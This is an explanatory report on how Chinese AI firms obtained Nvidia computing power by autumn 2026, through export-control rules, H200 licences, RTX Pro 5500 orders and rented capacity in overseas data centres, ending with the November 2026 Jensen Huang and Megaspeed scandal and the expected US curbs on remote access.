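# Chinese AI firms' rush for Nvidia computing power during the Jensen Huang scandal of November 2026

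## Which Nvidia chips China could get by autumn 2026

In mid-November 2026 Chinese AI companies hurried to reserve Nvidia computing capacity in data centres outside China, fearing that a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would lead to tighter US export controls. Huang resigned on 12 November, and the next day Reuters counted about $3.2 billion of projects in China designed around Nvidia chips that US rules restrict. On 16 November the US government announced that data centres abroad would need a licence to supply Chinese clients with large amounts of computing power, and the rule took effect on 19 November (Kok, Yew and Ng, *Jensen Huang is back*, 2026).

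By autumn 2026, Chinese companies could not freely buy Nvidia's best chips at home, which helps explain their hurry. US export controls and Chinese import restrictions both limited what they could buy, and Nvidia could supply only small quantities of the most powerful chip that US rules still allowed it to sell to China.

### What the chips do

An AI accelerator is a processor built for training and running AI models. The leading accelerators are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, which were developed from chips for video games. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training or running it mostly means multiplying those weights by other numbers. An accelerator can do many thousands of these multiplications at once, compared with a few for an ordinary processor.

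Training sets a model's weights. Developers feed the model text, measure the error in its predictions, adjust the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeat this over trillions of words. One chip would take far too long, so thousands share the work and must exchange their corrections after each step. If the links between them are slow, expensive arithmetic units sit idle.

Running a finished model, called inference, does not change its weights. The chip reads the weights from memory to produce each fragment of an answer, so memory speed often limits how fast the model responds. A few chips can handle a request, so a company can spread requests across many separate machines.

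US rules measure a chip's processing power by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 (989 × 16). The other TPP figures below are calculated the same way from Nvidia's published specifications.

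| Chip | TPP (approx.) | Memory bandwidth | Sale to China, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 3.35 TB/s | Licence needed since 2022; eligible for case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 3.35 TB/s | Free of licence until late 2023; licence needed since |
| H20 | 2,400 | 4.0 TB/s | Licence needed since April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 TB/s | Licence needed; case-by-case review since January 2026 |
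| B200, B300 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 or more | 8 TB/s | Barred |

The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has larger and faster memory. Blackwell chips do arithmetic more than twice as fast as either. The H20, which Nvidia made for China, has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but faster memory, so it is respectable for inference but weak for training.

### Washington's limits, 2022 to 2026

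The first limits came in late August 2022, when US officials told Nvidia and its rival AMD by letter that certain chips would need a licence for China, according to a note by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer-Related Export Controls and End-Use Controls*. On 7 October, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, followed with a general rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022).

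That rule restricted only chips that both scored at least 4,800 on the arithmetic measure and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The H100 met both conditions, so Nvidia kept its arithmetic performance, slowed its links to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result in China as the H800. The slower links were a handicap, but DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory, still trained its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 H800s, using software written to make the most of the limited bandwidth.

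In October 2023 BIS dropped the test of link speed. It now restricted the strongest data-centre chips on TPP alone, and weaker ones on both TPP and performance density (TPP divided by the area of the chip). According to the trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily, the lower tier covered chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and also chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if they were dense enough. The density measure stops chipmakers from avoiding the limit by splitting one large chip into several small ones. BIS said that some chips under the old limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". The H800 was one of them, with a TPP more than three times the 4,800 limit.

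Nvidia responded next with the H20, whose TPP is just under 2,400. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export that chip to China too, but it relented within months. The Trump administration first allowed H20 sales case by case and later extended the policy to the H200, as Ng recounts in *Would Jensen Huang's fall dent China's AI ambitions?* (2026).

The H200 decision was the larger step because the chip has more than six times the H20's computing power. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to the legal-news site JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the terms five weeks later and took effect on 15 January. Until then officials had reviewed such applications under a presumption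 of denial, rejecting them unless the applicant could overcome it. Under the new policy they would review applications case by case if the chip had a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Those limits allow the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X but exclude every Blackwell data-centre chip.

An exporter had a good deal to prove:

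- The chip was already on commercial sale in the United States, supply there was sufficient, and exports would neither delay American orders nor take factory capacity from them.
- The computing power shipped to China in that product would not exceed half of what American customers had received.
- The buyer was not a military user, kept the chips physically secure and screened its own customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had tested samples from every shipment.

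The rule also covered remote use of the chips over the internet. An applicant had to list the intended remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. A buyer that rented out the chips needed authorisation from BIS to pass on model weights trained on them to users not covered by the licence.

Two kinds of sale still faced a presumption of denial. One was shipments to China from a third country, which the law firm Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) highlights. The other was sales to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, could hope to get H200s for a data centre near Beijing, but had almost no chance of a licence to put its own in Malaysia. It could still rent computing power there from a non-Chinese company, a practice that had been growing since 2022.

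Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler argued that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" when he announced the policy in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Huang had long argued similarly that if China couldn't get American chips, it would build its own and US companies would lose the revenue. His argument depends on China being willing to buy American chips.

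### Beijing's own limits

The assumption was open to doubt from the start. On the day BIS issued the rule, a Bloomberg notice by Roy (2026), *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, pointed readers to a remark by Trump adviser David Sacks that China was "rejecting" the H200.

Chinese companies wanted the chip, but their government hesitated because every large purchase deepened a dependence that Washington could exploit and took orders away from Chinese accelerator designers such as Huawei and Cambricon. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University, who advises China's Foreign Ministry, told Ng that the country was split between those who would keep buying American chips for their performance and those who would concentrate on domestic ones.

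The policy that emerged looks like a compromise between these camps, though it is known only from press reports. Reuters reported that by May 2026 Washington had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July the technology publication The Information reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could receive permission to buy limited quantities for training. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. Beijing wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference. That division makes engineering sense, because a weaker chip is less of a disadvantage in inference than in training.

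In August ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, but most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips* also reported the electricity shortage and attributed the Chinese regulator's approval to pressure from ByteDance.

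Estimates of the stockpile had grown by November. On 5 November Reuters reported, in a story AsiaOne ran as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, three times the ceiling The Information had reported in July. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 of the chips in recent months, and small additional quantities had arrived through intermediaries, but Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

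The figure of 600,000 is firmer than the figure of 10,000 per company, because two people familiar with the matter gave Reuters the first and only one source gave it the second. Neither Nvidia nor the Chinese ministries responded. The August stories describe an approval that required most chips to stay in Hong Kong, whereas the November story describes chips still waiting for permission to leave. In both accounts, most of the H200s that Washington had cleared for export were not being used in mainland data centres. Later that month Nvidia confirmed that it had stopped shipping the chip to China.

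Prices in the unofficial market also suggest that Chinese buyers lacked a ready official supply. A server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) on the mainland by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. Sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan for servers with Blackwell chips, which no Chinese buyer could lawfully import.

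### Three million workstation cards

The scarcity helps explain a strange order book. In September 2026 Nvidia published a product page, without a press release, for the RTX Pro 5500, a card for the powerful desktop computers that engineers and film studios use. According to Lilly's *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7* (2026), it has as many processing cores as Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, but 84 gigabytes of memory instead of 32.

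Within weeks Chinese companies were ordering the card in quantities too large for design work. On 9 October shares in Tansun Technology, which supplies banking software and rents out computing power as a sideline, closed 12% higher on news of a deal for 20,000 cards, according to Yicai Global's *Tansun Surges on News of Deal to Purchase 20,000 Nvidia GPUs* (2026). On 20 October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had together ordered more than 3 million. Two sources put the price at about $11,400 a card, which brought the orders to over $35 billion. Orders from all customers in China had passed 6 million cards, according to the Reuters text in BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026).

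Nvidia warned customers it could not guarantee delivery. One source said partners might get 5% to 10% of what they had asked for. Another said Nvidia could make no more than 3 million of the cards in 2027 for the whole world, half of what China alone had ordered. Production was limited by factory space at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Two sources expected Nvidia to use much of its share of that space for Rubin, its next platform for large data centres.

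A Bloomberg report of 4 November sounded bleaker, but the 1% figure repeated in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order* covers only four months. According to the summary in Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026), buyers expected thousands of cards by December and tens of thousands in February 2027, and one large buyer internally projected cumulative deliveries of up to 700,000 by the end of 2027. That would be about 12% of the orders, slightly above the range Reuters had heard.

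Tom's Hardware's *China's tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* describes the $35 billion as money spent, but the figure is the value of orders that Nvidia mostly could not fill. Buyers who expect rationing also have a motive to order more than they need. The orders are good evidence of how short of chips these companies felt, but they don't reliably show how many the companies would ever pay for.

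Reuters's three sources said the companies wanted the cards mainly for inference, as Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*. A year earlier, the same companies had shown little interest in a similar card, the RTX 6000D, because they hoped Washington would soon allow something better, but that hope had faded by October 2026.

The card is usable but slow for inference. Its memory delivers 1,398 gigabytes a second, less than half the rate of an H100. Nvidia probably chose that figure to stay below the threshold in Washington's April 2025 licence requirement, which press accounts put at 1,400. If a model has 70 gigabytes of weights, the card has to read all of them to produce each fragment of text for a single user. It can do this about 20 times a second, while an H200 can do it nearly 70 times. The difference matters less when the card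 serves many users at once, because each reading of the weights can then advance many answers. A company can also compensate for the low speed by using more cards.

Adding more cards helps much less in training. Nvidia's data-centre chips exchange corrections to the model over dedicated links, which carry 900 gigabytes a second in the H100. Its Blackwell workstation cards lack these links and use the computer's expansion slot, which carries about 128 gigabytes a second. Each extra card adds computing power but also traffic over these slower connections, so in a large enough training run the cards spend much of their time waiting for data. Even a full delivery of 3 million cards would therefore have left ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent short of machines to train their next large models. Blackwell data-centre chips were best suited to that work, and the lawful way to use them was to rent them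 abroad.

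## How Chinese firms came to rent Nvidia computing power abroad, 2022 to 2026

Chinese technology companies turned to data centres abroad after the first US export controls of 2022, and by late 2026 these centres supplied perhaps a quarter to a third of their AI computing power. This was legal for most of the companies until November 2026, because US rules controlled where a chip went and who could own it there but did not stop a foreign owner from letting Chinese customers use it over the internet.

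### How a rental works

A Chinese laboratory that wants to train a model on Blackwell chips in Malaysia can't own the chips, since Washington would almost certainly refuse it a licence. It looks instead for an operator, a company based outside China that buys the servers and sells time on them. Until November 2026, such an operator could bring Blackwell servers into Malaysia without a US licence. It would find space in a data centre, link the servers into a cluster fast enough for training, and rent the cluster to customers.

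The laboratory signs a contract to rent a set number of chips for a set period. A longer contract lets the operator recover more of the servers' cost from a single customer.

The laboratory's engineers then send their code and training text to the site. These files are small by a data centre's standards. A training set of 15 trillion word fragments, at about four bytes each, takes up 60 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit line can carry in about 13 hours. The cluster trains on the text for weeks or months while the engineers monitor the run from China and restart it when a machine fails.

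When training ends, the laboratory transfers the model's weights back to China. Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fit on a single large hard drive and take under 40 minutes to send over the same line. The scarce hardware stays in Malaysia, but the laboratory can copy the weights onto any machine with enough memory.

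Computing power abroad suits training better than inference, because a delay of a fraction of a second bothers a chatbot's users but doesn't matter in training. *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August 2026 article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经), reports that many companies had settled on a compromise that people in the trade call "train abroad, run at home". This fits Beijing's wish that companies use Chinese processors for inference.

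Customers who rent computing power may have to share capacity and wait for the operator to install new hardware, according to a Tom's Hardware article on Chinese plans to rent Nvidia's Rubin chips. The big American cloud companies can tune their software closely to machines they own and reserve huge clusters for long runs, while a renter usually has less control over both.

Even so, the largest Chinese companies rented computing power abroad. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-east Asian data centres. According to TechSpot's account of the story, the newspaper's sources described a steady move abroad since April, when Washington began requiring a licence for the H20. The companies leased capacity from non-Chinese operators, typically on H100-family and older A100 chips. A Singapore-based data-centre executive called the arrangement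 "an obvious choice" for customers who wanted the best hardware and a structure that complied with US rules.

Washington allowed H20 sales again within months, but the sudden loss of access had given Chinese companies good reason to arrange another supply. Renting abroad also got them better chips than the H20, so they would probably have kept doing it even with a secure supply at home.

### Why export controls did not reach it

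US export rules treat an AI chip as a physical good. They apply when someone ships the chip to another country, sends it on to a third or transfers it within the country where it is. A customer in Beijing who runs a job on a cluster in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, does none of these things, because the customer is buying a service and the chips stay where their lawful owner installed them.

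Some conduct remained illegal. Caijing lists three offences:

- A company on a US blacklist rented controlled computing power abroad without permission.
- A customer hid its real owner behind a foreign shell company, or gave the provider false documents.
- Someone moved the chips themselves to China.

The last of these is diversion. Investigators in the US and Singapore suspected Megaspeed, the Singapore operator at the centre of the Huang scandal, of diverting chips. Diversion is easy to confuse with renting because the same operator could do both with the same kind of server. In a lawful rental, though, an inspector who visited the data centre would find every chip in its rack.

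Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips inside the United States. In 2024 The Information reported that ByteDance was renting top Nvidia chips from the American cloud company Oracle and using them there, as TweakTown's *Loophole* recounts. Two anonymous sources said that China Telecom had made similar arrangements with other cloud providers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think-tank, therefore identifies two loopholes, one for data centres abroad and one for those in America, and argues for closing both at once. If Washington closed only the foreign one, Chinese customers could turn to the domestic one.

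The Biden administration tried to limit the supply of chips to places where Chinese companies might rent them. Its AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, sorted the world into tiers and capped what most countries could import. Each country in the middle tier, which included Malaysia, could import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). That is equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, which have a TPP of about 15,800 each. A country could double its allowance by aligning its rules with Washington's, and cloud companies vetted by the US government could build there outside the cap.

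The rule would have been a poorly targeted way to limit renting, because it restricted a Malaysian operator with no Chinese customers as much as one with only Chinese customers. It also angered governments that had done nothing to help China, since it put Switzerland in the same tier as Saudi Arabia. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and never enforced it, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) records. That document is the November rule, which formally rescinded the Biden rule.

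A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would instead expand the definition of an export to include remote use of a controlled chip, so that BIS could require a licence for it. If BIS used this power, cloud providers would have to check that their customers and end users were unrestricted or held a licence, and BIS could penalise providers in the United States or abroad that failed to do so. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, Caijing reports, but it was still in the Senate in August.

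A day after the House vote, BIS required exporters of H200s to China to list the chips' remote users, yet a ByteDance engineer could still use much stronger chips in Johor without being listed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies trying to get round shipment limits. It also explained that a government might hesitate to restrict access because policing a chip's use over years takes far more supervision than stopping a crate at a port, and because it costs American companies business. Nvidia opposed wider controls on overseas data centres, according to The Information.

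The Chinese model Kimi K3, which performed close to the best American systems on many tests, changed the mood in Washington. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, accused its developer, Moonshot, of copying the abilities of Anthropic's top model by training on its answers, a technique called distillation. He also accused Moonshot of seeking to evade US controls by training in Thailand on a cluster of Nvidia GB300s, which are machines built around Blackwell chips. China's foreign ministry replied in general terms, crediting the country's progress to self-reliance and openness and objecting to the politicisation of technology.

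If Moonshot only rented lawfully imported machines, the rules allowed what the second accusation described. By early August, BIS had begun to map how Chinese companies were legally renting Nvidia chips overseas, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) reported that at the end of that month officials were considering extending the controls from shipments to remote use. Chinese firms and the companies renting to them therefore had at least three months' warning before the Huang scandal that the US might restrict these rentals.

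### Landlords, operators and lenders

A rental often involves a landlord as well as an operator. The landlord builds the data centre and supplies floor space, electricity and cooling, while the operator owns the servers. Some companies fill both roles.

In the mainland Chinese market, GDS rents out space and power, while Range Intelligent buys servers itself and puts them into service once it has firm orders, according to DoNews' *万国数据474亿有息负债压顶，靠DayOne赚了30亿、AI算力爆发主营利润却下滑*. A company like Range earns more from each building but takes on the risk of owning machines that age quickly, which GDS leaves to its customers.

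DayOne, based in Singapore, started in 2022 as GDS's international business and became independent in 2025. It is the best-documented landlord in this trade because it publicly filed for a Nasdaq listing in October 2026. It treats Singapore, Johor and the Indonesian island of Batam as one region, where Singapore provides the network connections and the other two provide cheaper land and power. By its own count, it had about a third of the region's data-centre market, measured by the capacity customers had booked.

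DayOne rents out data center space by the megawatt, and its customers install their own servers, according to 杨 (2026), in *数据中心建造商 DayOne 冲刺纳斯达克*. Contracts generally last 10 to 15 years and are take-or-pay, meaning the customer owes the rent whether or not it uses the space. In September 2026 DayOne had 962 megawatts in service and 1,328 under construction. Customers had booked about 2,300 megawatts, almost exactly the total, so DayOne seems to build mostly to order.

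Most of those orders came from a few customers. DayOne's prospectus describes its unnamed largest customer as a technology company with a leading global short-video platform. This customer provided 69.4% of DayOne's revenue in 2025 and 69.2% in the first half of 2026, according to 郑 (2026) in *字节撑起近七成生意，数据中心DayOne 赴美上市遇冷？*. The Information identified it as ByteDance, and Reuters drew the same conclusion. Oracle came second with about 15%.

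The 69% figure is documented, but it measures rent for buildings and is weak evidence about Nvidia chips. ByteDance had booked 838 megawatts in Malaysia, Thailand and Finland, reportedly for its video and e-commerce businesses. TikTok needs many ordinary servers to store and deliver video. ByteDance would also have needed a US licence to lawfully fill DayOne's halls with its own restricted chips. If it used such chips there, they should have belonged to an operator from another country that also rented space. Oracle might be one, given its earlier dealings with ByteDance, but DayOne's revenue figures can't confirm or rule that out.

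DayOne was due to become less dependent on ByteDance, which accounted for less than half of its future contracts. It would still rely heavily on one company while spending far more than it took in. In the first half of 2026 it took in $512 million and spent $3.11 billion on equipment, land and construction. Its operations generated only $14 million in cash, so shareholders and banks paid for the rest.

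Banks lend to such a company largely on the basis of its leases. A developer signs a long contract with a big customer, shows the bank the rent it expects, and borrows against that rent to pay for construction (황, 2026, *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*). DayOne owed $4.43 billion in interest-bearing loans at the end of June 2026. In October it secured another $3.67 billion of financing for its Johor sites. On 5 November it took a further bank loan of HK$1.86 billion (about $237 million) to refinance and expand in Hong Kong.

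For a lender, a take-or-pay lease with ByteDance looks like excellent security, because ByteDance is rich and has promised to pay even for halls it leaves empty. But the lease also exposes the lender to a decision in Washington that neither ByteDance nor the data centre operator controls. The risk is greater for operators that borrow to buy the chips. If the tenant leaves, an American cloud company may want the building for its scarce power connection, but the chips lose value every year, so whoever holds them has to find a new customer quickly.

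Kok and colleagues report that banks were also considering a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, but paused work on it after the November rule. Damac, a property company from the United Arab Emirates, reportedly provided Alibaba with Nvidia computing infrastructure.

Stock-market investors had become wary before the scandal broke. DayOne had hoped to raise up to $5 billion at a valuation of around $20 billion. By 21 October it was considering raising only $2.5 billion to $3 billion, or delaying the offering. Worries about China can explain only part of this wariness, because Firmus, an Australian data-centre company backed by Nvidia, had shelved its own $5 billion offering on 9 October over its debts and short record.

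The building boom in Malaysia went well beyond DayOne. Johor's contracted data-centre capacity rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300, according to Structure Research figures cited by Caijing. In the first nine months of 2026, Malaysia approved 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly $30 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing, 35.2% of all the investment it approved, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026).

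The share of this meant for Chinese customers is much less certain. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project told Mustaffa that operators had contracted for large amounts of electricity ahead of demand, with half of it reserved for Chinese clients. This is one anonymous person's account, and operators might never have used some of the power they had booked. American companies were also building heavily in Malaysia.

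### How much computing power Chinese companies rented

Megawatts are a poor guide to how many chips Chinese companies were using. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so ByteDance's 838 megawatts at DayOne could in theory run some 600,000 of them. The real number must be far lower if ByteDance uses the space mainly for video and shopping. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate the computing power directly, usually in H100-equivalents. A Blackwell chip with a TPP of 36,000 counts as about 2.3 H100s.

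Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that Chinese companies get roughly 30% of their AI computing power from overseas data centres. Kok and colleagues quote the figure without explaining how Wang reached it, so it is hard to check.

In an October 2026 study, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think-tank, added up Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and overseas cloud capacity, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). It estimated a total of 4.6 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2026, of which Chinese companies rented about 1 million. *중 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026) reports that The Wall Street Journal gave IFP's shares as about 24% rented and 22% smuggled. One million out of 4.6 million is about 22% rather than 24%, but rounding could easily explain the difference.

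IFP used the study to urge the US government to tighten limits on overseas cloud access, and a large estimate helps its case. But other researchers using different methods reached a similar number for rented capacity.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random values for the uncertain inputs, and also estimated rented capacity at about 1 million H100-equivalents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, cites that result but gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million. The upper bound is an estimate of how much Chinese companies could be using of the capacity left over after American laboratories have rented theirs. The post says this figure is far out of line with reported deals and that the lower one is more likely if those reports are accurate.

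The total is uncertain too. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates. Aqib Zakaria counted supply, including shipments, smuggling, domestic production and cloud access, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague estimated how much computing the country's AI workloads would need and got 2.8 million. The second estimate gives the first only limited support, because the colleague already knew Zakaria's answer and admitted to a good deal of guesswork. If ChinaTalk's figures are right, Chinese companies rented over a third of their computing power, a higher share than either Hutong or IFP gives.

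Epoch AI, a research group that publishes widely used data on chips, estimated how many chips smugglers brought into China through 2025. *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes chips rented abroad, such as those in Johor, and it is close to the May post's lower bound only by coincidence.

Nobody outside the industry could do much better, because operators did not have to report who their customers were. ChinaTalk argued that the US government needed some form of know-your-customer scheme, like banks' identity checks, even if it never meant to block any rentals. Without one, the government could not tell how much computing power Chinese companies were using or for what.

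A later estimate is of the same order of magnitude as IFP's. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), published in December, estimates that if Washington shut off remote access and smuggling and also withdrew the H200 licences, America would have 12 times China's computing power in 2027 instead of 6 times. That implies China would lose about half of the computing power it would otherwise have, while IFP attributes 46% of the 2026 total to renting and smuggling together. This is only a loose check because Rhodium does not isolate the effect of renting.

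IFP also projected that, if earlier trends continued, rented capacity would nearly triple in 2027, from 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, while capacity inside China would grow by about two-thirds. Total capacity would rise from 4.6 million to 8.8 million, and rented capacity would account for 43% of the increase. The projection assumed that operators could get the chips and electricity on time and that Washington would not restrict renting.

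## The Huang scandal and the expectation of new US curbs, 29 October to 12 November

In the two weeks after 29 October 2026, it became much harder to assume that Washington would not restrict Chinese firms' renting of computing power overseas. Jensen Huang, the best-known opponent of tight chip controls, resigned after reports of his ties to an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer that US officials suspected of diverting chips to China. Officials had been working on a rule about remote access since at least August, and the scandal weakened the people most likely to delay it.

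### From the first report to the resignation

On 29 October the New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies had discovered a close relationship between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive who is not related to him. He later admitted an extramarital affair without naming the woman. On 11 November the newspaper reported a second affair, with an Nvidia executive who answered to him.

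The agencies' suspicions about Alice Huang turned this into a political matter. According to the New York Times passages in Political Wire's *Nvidia Chief Is Seen as Target of Chinese Spy Plot* (2026), they had been examining whether she steered advanced Nvidia chips to China and had concluded that she was passing information to Beijing. On 8 November, President Trump announced that the FBI was investigating.

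Nvidia's board vouched for Huang before it hired the lawyer Joon Kim to investigate. YAC News' *Nvidia board dismissed national security risks before investigating Jensen Huang* (2026) treats this sequence as a reason to doubt the board's independence. The company said that it had "no reason to believe" the relationship had compromised national security or Nvidia's secrets, but that the inquiry would examine all available information.

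The board, which had been preparing to oust Huang, met on 11 November to discuss his future, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in wake of affair*. The next day Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as chief executive, president and director with immediate effect, after 33 years. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer since 2013, became interim chief executive, and Harvey C. Jones became the board's first chairman. Nvidia's shares fell 10% before the market opened. Nvidia did not give a reason for the resignation in its announcement, as Zhang (2026) notes in *Nvidia CEO's exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech*.

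### What Huang had done for chip sales to China

US law lets the Commerce Department allow or block exports of advanced chips without Congress's approval, so a few people in the administration decided most of the policy. That gave an executive who could reach the president an unusual chance to change it.

Huang met Trump many times from January 2025 onwards while Nvidia lobbied for looser limits, according to *Trump's ties to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in the spotlight* (2026). Caputo and Curi (2026) write in *Scoop*, an Axios report of 11 November, that he largely convinced both Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that selling less powerful chips to China was good for US security. The decision to allow H200 sales was his biggest success.

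By the autumn, though, Nvidia had little direct business in China left to protect. In August it said that its revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centres was near zero and that it expected no change the next quarter. Overseas rentals were worth more to it, because every foreign operator with Chinese customers had to buy servers. Nvidia had warned in July that the Remote Access Security Act, the bill aimed at such rentals, could have "a material impact on our business", as Rozen (2026) reports in *Explainer-Tougher curbs on AI chip sales to China likely*.

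Chinese companies that rented computing power abroad thus had an ally in Nvidia, which had its own commercial reasons to defend the practice in Washington. Much of Nvidia's influence there rested on Huang's relationship with the president, so a scandal about him could change the outlook for the policy. The scandal also made his argument awkward to repeat, because officials who said that exports to China served American security now had to explain why the leading advocate of those exports had been close to a suspected Chinese agent.

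Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, expected Huang's departure to weaken Nvidia's influence and help the bills in Congress. Cheung thought Nvidia's new leaders might also reconsider their China strategy to regain policymakers' trust. The forecast was reasonable on 12 November but assumed that Huang would stay away. Trump reportedly lobbied for his return, and the board reinstated him 11 days after he resigned, according to *How Jensen Huang's Nvidia return could deepen US rift* (2026).

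### The allegations against Megaspeed

The affair raised questions about Jensen Huang's judgement. Because Alice Huang had worked for a large buyer of Nvidia servers, it also raised questions about how well Nvidia checked its customers and how well the Commerce Department checked Nvidia.

Megaspeed's total assets rose roughly 90-fold between late 2023 and 2024, to almost $3 billion, and its revenue went from nothing to more than $294 million, according to Singapore corporate records cited in AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026). These figures, which drew attention, are poor evidence of diversion, because a new operator that had just filled its data centres with expensive servers would also have large assets and little revenue.

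In 2025 Megaspeed was accused of illegally shipping advanced chips into China. That December it said there was "no evidence" of such exports, while Singapore opened its own investigation. On 12 November 2026, in its first statement since the scandal broke, Megaspeed said that it took US export law "extremely seriously" and had cooperated with BIS. It had also hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips. A count is a sensible test for diversion, but it would be more credible if someone other than Megaspeed had commissioned it.

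US officials had released no evidence for the spying allegation by 13 November, Ng reports, and AP could not independently confirm the newspaper reports about Huang's relationships. China's foreign ministry called the claims "purely unsubstantiated", and its spokeswoman Mao Ning accused Washington of inventing spy stories as a pretext for "technology blockades".

No public finding has established that Huang broke export law. On 22 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still asking who at Nvidia had known about possible compliance failures and how senior they were, according to *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), a report by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times on an American television interview. His questions suggest that the government suspected the company but had not yet worked out who, if anyone, was responsible.

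Chinese companies that lawfully rented chips abroad still had reason to worry about a diversion case, because Megaspeed operated in the same region and used the same kind of hardware as their suppliers. If officials doubted they could track chips in Singapore, they could restrict exports to the whole country, which would also limit the supply of machines for lawful rentals.

### The crackdown that Commerce delayed

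The Axios report gave Chinese companies a specific reason to expect action. It said that Trump had approved measures in May, in August and on 5 November against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, but that Lutnick and Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler had resisted carrying them out.

On 5 November, according to Caputo and Curi, Bessent confronted Lutnick in the White House Situation Room about his department's failure to impose controls, particularly on Megaspeed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sided with Bessent. Late that afternoon the group went to the Oval Office, where Trump called Elon Musk, who also favoured acting. Lutnick warned that the controls would "start a trade war with China", but Trump told the group to proceed. Lutnick then offered to "develop some options", but six days later the department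 had done nothing.

The story relies on six unnamed people who had heard the discussions or were briefed on them. Those it quotes are critical of Lutnick, so the story may exaggerate his obstruction. A Commerce Department spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the other claims.

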